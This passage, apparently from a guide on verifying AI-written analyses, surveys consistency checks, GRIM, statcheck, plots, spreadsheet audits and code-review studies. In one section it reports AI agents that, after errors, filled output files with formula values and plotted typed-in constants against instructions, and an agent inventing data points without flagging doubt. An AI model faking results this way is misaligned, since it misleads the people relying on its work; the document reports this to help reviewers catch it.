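Another kind of check tests whether reported numbers agree with each other, which doesn't require any idea of what the answer should be. Subgroups should add up to the total, percentages should match their counts, and the numbers in the text should match the output. These checks can be exact, so they can catch small errors that a rough estimate can't.

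In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors, only some of which a reader can catch by comparing the text with the output. In their data, an online shop had 1,844 times as many visits from the United States as from Colombia, but the altered text said "over 2,000". The exaggeration is only about 8%, but anyone who looks at the output can see it. Another statement said that 45% of visits by people aged 45 to 70 came from email, but the code had left out the age filter, so the figure was for all ages. Comparing the text with the output doesn't reveal this error, because the two match.

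The same is true of the omission fault. Half the patients got a call, so the two groups' readmission rates, 13% and 17%, average to the correct overall rate of 15%.

Counts are more useful. If the script compares the two groups with a standard t test, its output normally includes the degrees of freedom, which equal the number of rows minus two. For 10,000 admissions, that should be 9,998. The default fault would make it 8,798, and the join fault would make it 10,798 if the test used the same faulty table. Neither number looks odd by itself, but an analyst who knows the number of admissions can find both faults in a few seconds.

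### The GRIM test for impossible means

When answers are whole numbers, some means are impossible for a given number of people. Suppose 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a report gives the mean as 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 would give a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 would give 3.50, so no set of answers gives 3.47. Brown and Heathers (2016) turned this into a general check in *The GRIM test*. A reader multiplies the mean by the number of people, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by the number of people again, and checks whether the result matches the reported mean.

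The test is most powerful for small groups. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 pairs of decimals can occur, so a mean with random wrong decimals has an 80% chance of being impossible. With 75 people the chance is 25%, and with 100 or more it is zero. The test is more likely to catch at least one error when a report contains several wrong means. If six means from groups of 75 are all wrong, there is an 82% chance that at least one is impossible.

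Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals and found 71 with means or percentages that they could test. Of these, 36 (51%) contained at least one impossible number. They asked for the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems and obtained the data, or enough detail to check, for nine. All nine contained real reporting errors.

Other errors often caused the impossible means. Several articles gave the wrong number of participants or ignored missing answers. In one article, a spreadsheet formula selected the wrong cells and treated one group's mean and standard deviation as data points in another group. Two of the nine articles needed extensive corrections. Nobody knows how many wrong means passed the test, so the catch rate can't be calculated from these results.

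False alarms usually come from misunderstanding what a number represents. If each of the 20 people answered three questions and the report averages all 60 answers, a mean of 3.47 is possible, because 208 / 60 = 3.467. Brown and Heathers made this mistake with one of the nine articles, although that article turned out to have other errors. Missing answers and measurements that are not whole numbers can also cause false alarms. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) collects cases of misuse from journal debates and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers.

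The more important limit for AI-written analyses is that a correctly calculated mean of the wrong data always passes GRIM. GRIM would also not help in the readmission example, because costs are not whole numbers of dollars and, with 10,000 admissions, every percentage with one or two decimals is possible. However, GRIM needs only a printed summary, whereas methods for detecting false data in clinical trials often need the raw records.

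### Recalculating p-values with statcheck

Readers can check significance tests in a similar way. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. For a t test, the p-value can be calculated from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, so if a paper reports all three, readers can check whether they are consistent. The free program statcheck finds such results in a paper's text and recalculates the p-value.

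If a paper reports "t(28) = 2.20, p = .03", statcheck flags an inconsistency, because a t of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom gives p = .036, which rounds to .04. This error hardly matters, since both values are significant at the .05 level. If the paper had printed p = .06, statcheck would flag a gross inconsistency, because the printed value would not be significant but the recalculated one would be.

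The program's developers applied it to more than 250,000 p-values from papers published in eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency that may have affected the conclusion. The share of individual p-values that were wrong was much lower, because a paper with dozens of p-values was counted even if only one was wrong.

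Unusual but legitimate tests can cause false alarms. A one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, would halve the p-value in the example to 0.018, and a correction for running three tests could triple it to about 0.11. Statcheck also misses a lot because it works only on results in the strict format of the American Psychological Association (Pleunes, 2025, *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*). Pleunes investigated whether AI could extract results written in other ways.

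When an AI runs a statistical library and pastes in its output, the test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value will nearly always agree, even if the data are wrong. None of the five faults in the readmission example would cause a mismatch among these numbers. Recalculating them is more useful when the AI has retyped or summarised its results, or may have made them up.

### Recalculating the calculator paper's percentages

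People make these mistakes too. The typeset version of *When calculators lie* contains three percentages that don't match the counts beside them, all in the report of the third experiment.

| Count | Printed percentage | Recalculated percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 of 96 | 52.21% | 55.21% |
| 28 of 94 | 38.30% | 29.79% |
| 9 of 122 | 5.83% | 7.38% |

Dividing each pair of numbers takes less than a minute and reveals all three errors. GRIM, which uses only the percentage and the group size, would find two of them, because no whole number of people is 52.21% of 96 or 5.83% of 122. It would miss the third because 36 out of 94 people is 38.30%.

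A mismatch does not show which number is wrong. The 52.21% is probably a typing error, since it differs from the correct figure by one digit. The 5.83% is correct for 7 of 120, the result for the same question in the second experiment, so someone may have copied it from there. The 38.30% is correct for 36 of 94, which the paper reports for a different problem in the third experiment, so either the percentage or the count of 28 could be wrong. If the count is wrong, suspicion on the division problem rose from 15% to 38%, not 30%, after the offer of a prize, and the conclusion that incentives don't help looks even weaker.

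Recalculating also turns up a wrong year. In describing the second experiment, LaCour and colleagues give the grandmother's birth year as 1945. She would then be 49 in 1994, and adding 120% to her age would give 108, not the answer of 114. That answer fits 1942, the birth year they give elsewhere.

Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* repeated the 1945 figure and reported that 47% of students were not suspicious of the age of 114. The counts give 39% for the second experiment and 45% for the third. Subtracting the misprinted 52.21% from 100% leaves 47.79%, so the article's figure may well come from the misprint. The error would have been hard to spot in the article, because 47% is believable and the article did not print the counts beside it.

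## Running the code and looking at the plots

More than half of the researchers in O'Brien and colleagues' survey checked AI-written code by running it, and some used no other check. If a run finishes without an error message, the computer found the files and libraries it needed and could carry out every instruction it reached. This holds only for the input used. If a script has a rule for patients who die in hospital and the file contains no such patients, the computer never executes the rule. In a language such as Python, even a misspelled variable name in that rule would cause no error.

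A crash nearly always means that something is wrong, so running the code raises few false alarms. But it is a less useful check than it was, because agents now run their own code and fix most of the errors this reveals before a person runs it.

### Simulations that run but solve a different problem

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, measured how often AI-written simulations are wrong even though they run. They worked with MOOSE, a widely used program that reads instructions from an input file and simulates physical processes such as heat flow. They compiled 220 requests in ordinary scientific language, each with an expert's input file as the reference answer. Three models each had one attempt at every request, with no feedback.

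Each object listed in a MOOSE input file adds a known term to the equations. Song and colleagues wrote a program that looks up these objects in a table, reconstructs the equations, and compares them with the expert's, item by item. It also compares details such as coefficients and boundary conditions, which specify what happens at the edges. It doesn't run the simulation or rely on an AI's judgment. In tests on altered copies of the experts' files, it accepted all 962 copies that described the same physics in a different way. Of the 1,313 copies with different physics, it flagged 1,286 and reported the other 27 as undecided or unreadable.

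The first three rows of the table show the main results. In the other rows, the models also had to write down the specification they intended to follow.

| Model | Inputs that ran, of 220 | Of these, violated the expert's specification |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 (41%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 (59%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 (60%) |
| GPT-5.4, with written specification | 132 | 75 (57%) |
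| GPT-5.4 mini, with written specification | 78 | 52 (67%) |
| GPT-6 Luna, with written specification | 110 | 73 (66%) |
| GPT-6 Sol, with written specification | 143 | 97 (68%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, with written specification | 133 | 40 (30%) |

An input counted as running even if MOOSE hit an error after it started solving the equations. But 39% to 56% of the first three models' inputs that ran to completion also violated the specification, so this lenient definition does not explain the result.

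Running the inputs did catch many of the faulty ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 75 inputs that did not run and 59 that ran but violated the specification, so running them caught 75 of 134 faulty inputs, or 56%. The corresponding rates were 62% for GPT-5.4 and 70% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. These rates may be too high because they count inputs that the checking program could not fully decide as correct. An input that ran still had a large chance of being faulty, because most of the inputs were faulty to begin with.

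The violations usually changed the answer. Song and colleagues solved the three models' inputs for 98 of the requests and compared the results with the experts' solutions. Of the 63 comparable outputs with a violation, 56 were off by more than 1%, compared with 6 of the 48 that met every check. For the worst-affected quantity in each simulation, the median error among the violating outputs was 1.93 times the size of the correct solution. On this scale, a result of zero everywhere would have an error of 1, and one with the wrong sign everywhere an error of 2.

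Some of the violations may not be real errors, because the program would also flag a correct input that used different units, and Song and colleagues had to correct 34 of the experts' own files. The GPT models also ran with their reasoning switched off, so an agent that could reason and revise would probably do better. GPT-6.1 Terra's 30% shows that the rate can be much lower for some models, but it is still far too high to trust a simulation just because it ran.

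Song and colleagues also made five faulty simulations on purpose to show how believable such results can look. Each simulates a substance spreading through a rectangle with a round hole in it, and each has one change from the intended problem:

- the wall of the hole absorbs the substance instead of blocking it
- the file leaves out the term that adds or removes some of the substance
- the substance spreads equally easily everywhere, although it should spread more easily in some places than in others
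- the simulation calculates the final steady state instead of the change over time
- the substance starts out in the wrong places

All five runs finish and produce smooth, believable plots. Lines of equal concentration should meet a blocking wall at right angles but run parallel to a wall that holds the concentration at zero, so an expert might notice the first change. The steady state is harder to recognise because it could easily pass for a late moment in the intended simulation. Each plot also uses its own relative scale, so a result ten times too large would look the same as a correct one.

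### What a plot adds to the numbers

Plots can show a lot that summary statistics miss. The standard example is Anscombe's quartet, four sets of 11 points that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. In all four, the mean of x is 9, the mean of y is 7.5, the correlation is 0.82, and the best-fitting line is y = 3 + 0.5x, but the plots look very different. The first shows points scattered around a line, and the second shows a smooth curve. In the third, ten points lie on a line with a slope of about 0.35, and one outlier pulls the fitted slope up to 0.5. In the fourth, ten points have the same x, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh.

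Outliers are probably the most useful thing to look for in AI-written work. Suppose the unit fault in the readmission script affected only 100 typical admissions, because one small clinic stored its costs in cents. The mean would be $23,880, about twice the true value, and a rough estimate usually wouldn't reveal the error. But the axis of a histogram of individual costs would have to extend past a million dollars to include those admissions.

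Gaps are also easy to see. Yan and colleagues' agent lost a year of data in a join, which would leave a gap in a plot of rows per month. Plots can also show impossible shapes, such as a running total of admissions that goes down.

Plots are much less useful for catching errors that don't change their general shape. A bar that is 4% too tall looks normal because the correct bar isn't there for comparison. If a script drops rows at random, a histogram of the rest has nearly the same shape. Duplicated rows can be invisible in a scatter plot because each copy lies on top of the original. A wrong model often produces a curve as smooth as the correct model's.

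### The gorilla in the data

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested whether students would find an oddity that any plot of the data would show. They gave the students two files, one for men and one for women, with the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 invented people. A plot of one measure against the other showed a waving gorilla.

One group of students had to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and say what else they could conclude. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data. *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post that reanalyses the experiment, reports that 5 of the 19 students with hypotheses found the gorilla (26%), compared with 9 of the 14 without (64%). Yanai and Lercher describe the second group as almost five times more likely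 to find it, but that figure is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the percentages is about 2.4.

The experiment was small. The reported p-value of 0.034 is for a one-sided test, and it would have been 0.065 if one more student with hypotheses had found the gorilla. Bayesian Spectacles calculates that the results are about six times more likely if hypotheses make people miss the gorilla than if they make no difference, and calls this evidence relatively modest.

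Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) object in *The data-hypothesis relationship* that a gorilla has nothing to do with health data, so missing it is like a meteorologist missing a gorilla-shaped cloud. They also compare the hypotheses to a magician's misdirection. Yanai and Lercher (2021) reply in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that they wanted to know whether hypotheses distract people, and used the gorilla only to tell whether students had plotted the data. The reply is convincing for the purpose of checking. A gorilla among the step counts would also matter a lot to a real analyst, because it would mean that someone had made up the data.

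Many of the students with hypotheses never made a plot, so the experiment shows little about what people miss when they do look at one. *Jurassic Mark* (Boger, Most and Franconeri, 2021) tested that more directly. People saw seven scatter plots in quick succession and were asked which way the blue crosses sloped more often. In some of the plots, the green circles formed a dinosaur. With 2.5 seconds per plot, 11 of 18 people missed the dinosaur, compared with 2 of 19 in a group asked only to watch for anything unusual. With one second per plot, 14 of 15 people judging slopes missed it, compared with 5 of 20 watching for anything unusual.

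However, asking people to look for anything unusual can lead them to report things that aren't there. Five of the 17 people who reported the dinosaur in the slower version of that task also said they had seen a gorilla, although there was none. These samples are small too, and an analyst can look at a plot for longer than a few seconds. But someone who opens an AI's plot to see whether the phone call reduced readmissions is in much the same position as the people judging the blue crosses.

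Expectations can also affect how people read a plot. Yanai and Lercher (2021) showed 171 students a plot of invented data on wealth and happiness. Of those who had expected a positive correlation, 35% concluded there was one, compared with 13% of those who had expected a negative one. The plot partly supported both answers, because the correlation was negative overall but positive within each age group.

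AI models can also miss what is in a plot. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) describes giving the gorilla data to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now well out of date. Both models plotted the data and reported averages without mentioning anything strange. They noticed an odd pattern only after the user uploaded the plot as an image and told them to look at it. A plot in an AI's report is therefore not evidence that the AI examined it.

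### Five retractions over a reversed sign

Even experts who study an image for years can miss an error in it. Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published five papers on the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two proteins that carry substances across cell membranes. The structures were wrong because of a mistake in a program from Chang's laboratory.

The group used X-ray crystallography, in which researchers direct X-rays at a protein crystal and measure the brightness of the resulting spots. They use these measurements to calculate a three-dimensional map of the protein's electrons, then fit a model of the protein into it. Small differences in brightness between paired spots help distinguish the correct map from its mirror image. Chang's program swapped the spots in each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference and produced the mirror-image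 map.

In *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, Jeffrey (2009) deliberately made the same mistake with data from two other proteins. The usual quality statistics were almost identical to those for the correct data, and the maps were equally clear. This happened because a later step in the calculation also has two mirror-image solutions, and the reversed data matched the other one. In a sharp map, an expert would notice that the protein's helices coiled the wrong way, but Jeffrey found the direction of the coils very difficult to see at the resolution of the first MsbA paper.

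The first MsbA model had warning signs. It fitted the data poorly, which the group attributed to disorder in the crystal. They then fitted 16 copies of the model at once, which improved the score but made it a less reliable guide to whether the model was right. Gawrylewski reports in *Retractions unsettle structural bio* that biochemical evidence also pointed to a different structure. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins, said that he and his colleagues "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why".

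In September 2006, Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a much sharper structure of a related protein, which exposed the error. By the time Chang's group retracted the five papers, other researchers had cited them 729 times. The agreement between the papers was weak evidence that they were right, because they relied on the same software and the earlier structures influenced how the group interpreted the later maps. Higgins's doubts show that a plausibility check can detect a problem without leading to a correction if nobody can identify the error.

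### Agents that accept empty or invented output

Recent studies describe AI agents that make similar mistakes with their own results. In *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), agents had to reproduce the numerical results of 30 physics papers by writing the code from scratch. The best agent, which used GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34%, and no agent fully reproduced any of the papers. The tests date from March or earlier, so newer models may do better.

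In one task, an agent's scripts ran without an error but produced no output. When this happened, the agents almost never worked backwards to find the cause and typically accepted the result. In another task, a missing step shifted a laser pulse 500 femtoseconds from its correct position, which left the output window nearly empty. A person would notice either error immediately on opening or plotting the output.

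Invented output is harder to spot. In several tasks, an agent wrote a reasonable simulation, ran into errors or slow code, and then filled the output files with values from simple formulas, although the instructions forbade this. In one of them, the plotting scripts drew exponential curves from constants the agent had typed in instead of using the simulation. Some of the results were wrong by orders of magnitude, but a smooth exponential curve is what a reader might expect. To find the error, someone would have to check where the plotted numbers come from. Qiu and colleagues do not say how often agents invented data.

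A partly correct result can also mislead. One agent replaced a full model of the atomic nucleus with a much simpler one. The simpler model got total binding energies and nuclear sizes roughly right, but its energies for individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the task allowed an error of 0.5 million. Someone who checked only the best-known quantities would probably have accepted the result.

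In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to implement a published model of how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that fusion reactors will use as fuel, escapes from a ceramic. Radiation damage creates defects that trap the tritium, and heating removes some of them. Following an ambiguity in the original paper, Claude left out the term for this removal, so the simulation trapped too much tritium. The team found the omission through human review and extensive testing; automated checks alone did not reveal it.

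In a second project, the team asked an agent using GPT-5.4 to read data points off a published graph. The agent skipped some points and made up others without expressing any doubt, and the team eventually did the job by hand. This task didn't involve a simulation, but any later run using those points would have finished normally.

### The five faults in the readmission example

The readmission script runs to the end with any of its five faults, so running it catches none of them. Plots can in principle reveal all five, but most of the faults would not show up in the plots an analyst would make first.

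| Fault | What a typical plot shows | A plot that would reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A histogram of costs with a normal shape and an axis 100 times too high | The same histogram, if the analyst reads the axis |
| Join | A histogram of costs that looks normal | The number of times each admission appears in the table |
| Default | Readmission rates that look normal | The types of patient in the estimate beside those in the full data, if the missing fields are not random |
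| Boundary | An overall readmission rate of 14.5% | The number of counted readmissions on each day |
| Omission | Readmission rates of 13% with the call and 17% without | The same rates, separately for seriously ill and less ill patients |

Even the unit fault is easy to miss if the plotting software prints "1.2" on the axis and puts the multiplier "1e6" (one million) in a corner.

Whether the boundary fault is visible in a plot depends on the width of the bars. If readmissions were spread evenly over the 30 days, at 50 a day, a plot with one bar per day would have an obvious gap at day 30. With five-day bars, the last bar would show 200 readmissions instead of 250. That drop is larger than chance would usually produce, but it would probably look natural to anyone who expects readmissions to become rarer with time.

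For the omission fault, the analyst would first have to think of splitting the patients by how ill they were, which is the step the script left out. The separate plots would then show that the call made no difference in either group.

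## Reading spreadsheet formulas and program code

A plot shows the result of a calculation but not the steps that produced it. Checking those steps means reading the code, which came up in about a fifth of the accounts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. The reader works out what each line does and compares that with what it should do. This can reveal an error that barely changes the output, such as a wrong boundary, but only if the reader knows what the correct line would look like.

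Much of the evidence on how well people do this comes from spreadsheets, where each formula is a very short program.

### Errors in working spreadsheets

In *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) examined 50 spreadsheets that had been in use for some time. Their auditors were students and recent graduates in business or engineering, with several years of Excel experience and about ten hours of training. They spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and found errors in 47 of the 50. Of the 270,722 formulas, 1.79% contained an error.

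Some of these formulas still gave correct results. The most common error was hard-coding, where someone types a number into a formula instead of referring to the cell that contains it. The result can be correct until the number changes. If hard-coding isn't counted as an error, the error rate falls to about 1%.

More intensive inspections have found higher rates. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, lists three spreadsheets with errors in 1.2%, 2.2% and 2.5% of their cells, from a group of inspections that each took about a week of one person's time. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people built spreadsheets for set tasks and made errors in 3.9% of cells on average. The rates for program code are similar, at 1.9% to 3.7% of lines in four large collections of industrial data.

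An audit counts only the errors that auditors notice, and auditors probably miss most omissions. Of the 483 separate errors that Powell and colleagues recorded, only 13 (3%) were omissions. In one laboratory experiment that Panko describes, where the researchers knew what each spreadsheet should contain, omissions made up 31% of the errors. The tasks and categories differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But Powell and colleagues' auditors had no access to the people who had built the spreadsheets, so they often couldn't know what was missing.

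The auditors found many of the errors without reading formulas one by one. Their software drew a map of each sheet, showing which cells contained numbers, text or formulas and which formulas were copies of others. Cells that broke the pattern stood out, which led the auditors to 44% of the errors. Automatic tests led them to another 34%, but the tests missed 64% of the faulty cells, and 90% of their warnings were false alarms. The auditors found 18% by reading the remaining formulas, a share that was low partly because they did this last.

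*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) reported very poor results for two auditing programs on errors that people had made naturally. The study did not use the programs' maps, which may explain much of the difference. Those maps depend on a grid of copied formulas, which a script doesn't have, so a reader of AI-written code can't use them.

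### How many planted errors people find

In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996) planted eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet and asked 113 MBA students to find them. Four groups saw it on paper or on screen, with or without the formulas. A fifth group had a printout with each formula in small type below its result.

The students found only about half of the errors. Those with paper copies found more than those with only a screen, but took longer. Students who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers. This suggests that supplying the code along with AI-generated results does not by itself help people find errors.

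In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko had 60 undergraduates inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, and tried to stop them from rushing. Working alone, they caught 63% of the errors. They then inspected it again in groups of three, which raised the catch rate to 83%. The groups only combined the errors their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found alone.

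If the three members' misses had been independent and all the errors equally hard to find, combining their lists would have caught 1 − 0.37³ = 95% of the errors. The actual figure was lower because members tended to miss the same errors. Groups helped most with the errors that were hardest to find, so a second reader is still useful. However, meeting seems to add little beyond combining the lists.

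The 63% detection rate is typical. Aurigemma and Panko cite a pooled result from eight experiments, in which 982 participants also found 63% of the planted errors.

That average covers very different kinds of error. According to Panko's 2000 review, inspectors caught close to 90% of typing errors and pointing errors (references to the wrong cell) in short formulas, but a much smaller share of logic errors, omissions, and pointing errors in long formulas. In a 2004 study by Anderson, which Panko summarises, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60% caught even the easiest ones. Half of the errors had catch rates below 40%, three had rates below 10%, and nobody found all 14.

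People also overestimate how well they have done. The students in Panko's inspection experiment were overconfident when they worked alone. In another experiment, Panko and a colleague asked people who had built a spreadsheet to estimate the chance that they had made an error. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% of the people had made one. Later, in class, well over half raised their hands when asked if they thought they were among the 14% with no errors.

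One likely reason is that people remember the errors they find and usually never learn about the ones they miss. Panko applies this to the habit of checking whether a spreadsheet's results look reasonable. Someone who finds a few errors this way thinks they are good at finding errors, and someone who finds none concludes that the spreadsheet is correct. Panko calls the habit a "whiskey cure", after the most popular ineffective cold remedy. He still recommends it because it takes little effort, but he recommends further checks as well.

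### The Reinhart-Rogoff spreadsheet

The best-known spreadsheet error in economics affected *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. The paper reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average since the Second World War. Politicians in several countries cited the paper when arguing for spending cuts, yet the error went unnoticed for three years.

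Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a class and couldn't. He asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their spreadsheet, and they sent it. Its formula for the average stopped five rows too early, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. In 2013, Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published a corrected figure of 2.2% growth a year.

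The formula error alone changed the average by only about 0.3 percentage points. Most of the difference came from missing years of data and from giving every country equal weight, so that a single year in New Zealand, with growth of −7.6%, counted as much as 19 years in the United Kingdom. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but defended the weighting.

Anyone who clicked on the cell could have seen the short range in seconds, but readers of the paper saw only the result, which was not absurd enough to reveal the mistake. The weighting was harder to catch by reading the formula because the formula did what its authors intended. A reader would have had to ask whether countries or years should count equally.

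### Inspecting program code

Software engineers have a much more thorough way of reading code, called formal code inspection, which Michael Fagan developed in the 1970s. In the usual procedure, as Panko describes it, a team of three to eight people first goes through the program together, line by line, to make sure everyone understands what each part is for. The members then read it separately and note errors. Finally, they meet, or use shared software, to decide which reported errors are real.

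According to Panko, teams typically catch 60% to 80% of the errors in a piece of code this way, but a single reader catches only 20% to 40%. Single readers did worse than people in the spreadsheet experiments, perhaps because a program is usually harder to follow than a one-page spreadsheet.

*A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (Myers, 1978) describes an early experiment in which 59 experienced professionals looked for errors in a small program using seven methods. Reading the code in a group was as effective as methods that involved running it. Pairs who worked separately and then combined their findings got the best results for the effort, which fits with Panko's later result. Participants differed enormously in how many errors they found, and each method was better at finding some kinds of error than others.

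In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1987), Victor Basili and Richard Selby had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in programs by reading the code and by two methods of testing it. The professionals found more faults, and found them faster, by reading than by either testing method. The students' results were mixed. Reading was best for finding faults in how parts of a program fit together, while testing against the specification was best for finding faults in the order and conditions in which the program carried out its steps. Readers also estimated most accurately what share of the faults they had found, so overconfidence may be less of a problem when people read systematically.

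These results are encouraging for reading, but they come from people who read slowly. Panko recommends reading no more than about 100 lines an hour, for about an hour at a time, because people find fewer errors when they read faster or for longer. Someone who skims a 200-line script in five minutes is reading at about 24 times the recommended maximum speed.

Panko does not give catch rates for different reading speeds, and other evidence on speed is indirect. In a study by Galletta and colleagues, students who worked from paper copies took longer and found more errors. Such comparisons can't isolate the effect of time, since careful people may both read slowly and know what to look for. There is little reason to expect a five-minute skim to catch even the 20% to 40% of errors that a single inspector finds.

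### Everyday code review and security flaws

Most software teams now use a lighter form of review, in which one or more colleagues read and comment on a programmer's proposed change, often called a pull request, before it becomes part of the program. Much of the discussion is about making the code easier to read or maintain, not whether it gives the right answer. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (2014), Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues classified more than 1,400 changes made during review in two projects. About three-quarters were of this kind, and only about a quarter concerned what the code did.

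Experiments with planted flaws show how many functional errors reviewers miss, which these counts don't. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them working in software, to review about 140 lines of code, without telling them that the study was about security. The code had two versions, and both failed to check their input. One allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into an input field. The other didn't check whether a number was negative before accepting it.

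Of the 80 reviewers who had the SQL version, 52 (65%) found the flaw, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) who had the version with an unchecked number. Both flaws have the same cause and much the same remedy. Many of those who found the SQL flaw said it was common and easy to notice, whereas the unchecked number has no familiar pattern.

Braz and colleagues then told the reviewers who had missed the flaw that the code contained a security problem and asked them to look again. On this second look, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL flaw found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. Sixty people, or 41% of the total, never found the flaw in their version.

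The code also contained an ordinary bug, a rare case that the program handled wrongly, and 76 of the 146 reviewers (52%) found it on the first reading. Nobody found it on the second reading, when they were looking for a security problem. Some reviewers who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the security flaw, so finding one error can make people stop looking for others.

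Telling reviewers what to look for can make a much bigger difference. In *Less is More* (2022), 150 people reviewed 160 lines of code with two security flaws. The program sometimes wrote users' passwords to a log file, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method. The table shows how many reviewers found each flaw.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
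|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Use a 22-item security checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Use a 7-item security checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

(The paper gives the last percentage as 61%, which does not match its counts.)

Simply telling reviewers to look for security problems increased the catch rate for the log flaw from 3% to 46%. The checklists added little, although the longer one had an item for each flaw. Several reviewers without special instructions said they had concentrated on other things, such as code structure. Others didn't know enough, which an instruction can't fix. Reading with a specific question in mind, such as what happens to rows with missing values, probably also helps when checking an AI's script, but the reader has to think of the question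 first.

### How well people review AI-written code

Few controlled studies measure how many errors people catch in AI-written code, and there are still no good estimates of the share they catch in complete programs from current models. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) came close in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, an experiment in which 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four short pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Because they were studying bias, they reported ratings and comment counts but not the share of bugs found. Some engineers left no comments even on code with bugs, and the researchers eventually required at least one. A label saying that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to the ratings, but the engineers rated the same code higher when the label gave the author a senior job title.

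The clearest measurement is for assertions rather than whole programs. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a result has a required property and reports an error if it doesn't. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. Participants saw a short function, which they were to assume was correct, and judged whether an AI-written assertion about it was right. The errors were real mistakes made by the AI models.

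The programmers rejected only 49% of the incorrect assertions (the catch rate) and 26% of the correct ones (the false alarm rate). At those rates, if 20% of the assertions had been wrong, about 15% of those the programmers accepted would be wrong. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or not, and more experienced programmers were no more accurate.

The most misleading assertion tested a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without repeats. The assertion didn't remove repeats from its own version of the list, so it could reject a correct answer. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error. As with the join fault, the code looks right unless the reader thinks about duplicates.

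Kaufman and Murali also asked ten programmers to think aloud. Many compared the assertion with the function's description one requirement at a time, which worked well when the two matched up neatly. Programmers often tried an example that might break the assertion, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were wrong. In the main experiment, people who accepted an incorrect assertion spent an average of 97 seconds on it, compared with 123 seconds for people who rejected it.

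The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, and the functions were only a few lines long. A newer model would make fewer of these mistakes, but the remaining ones might not be easier to spot.

An older study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), did use longer AI-written answers. It had people plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then paid other reviewers to criticise the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each piece, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than AI reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that people wrote short reviews. Some reviewers also didn't know the libraries involved, and some bugs were hard to find. The people who planted the bugs had tried to make them hard for an AI reviewer to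 find, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the humans.

People may catch even less when review is only a small part of their task. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers wrote software with an AI assistant. Only two developers caught security problems that nobody had mentioned. One saw that the AI's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change another person's profile. The other found a problem by asking the AI whether there were any more security concerns, not by reading the code.

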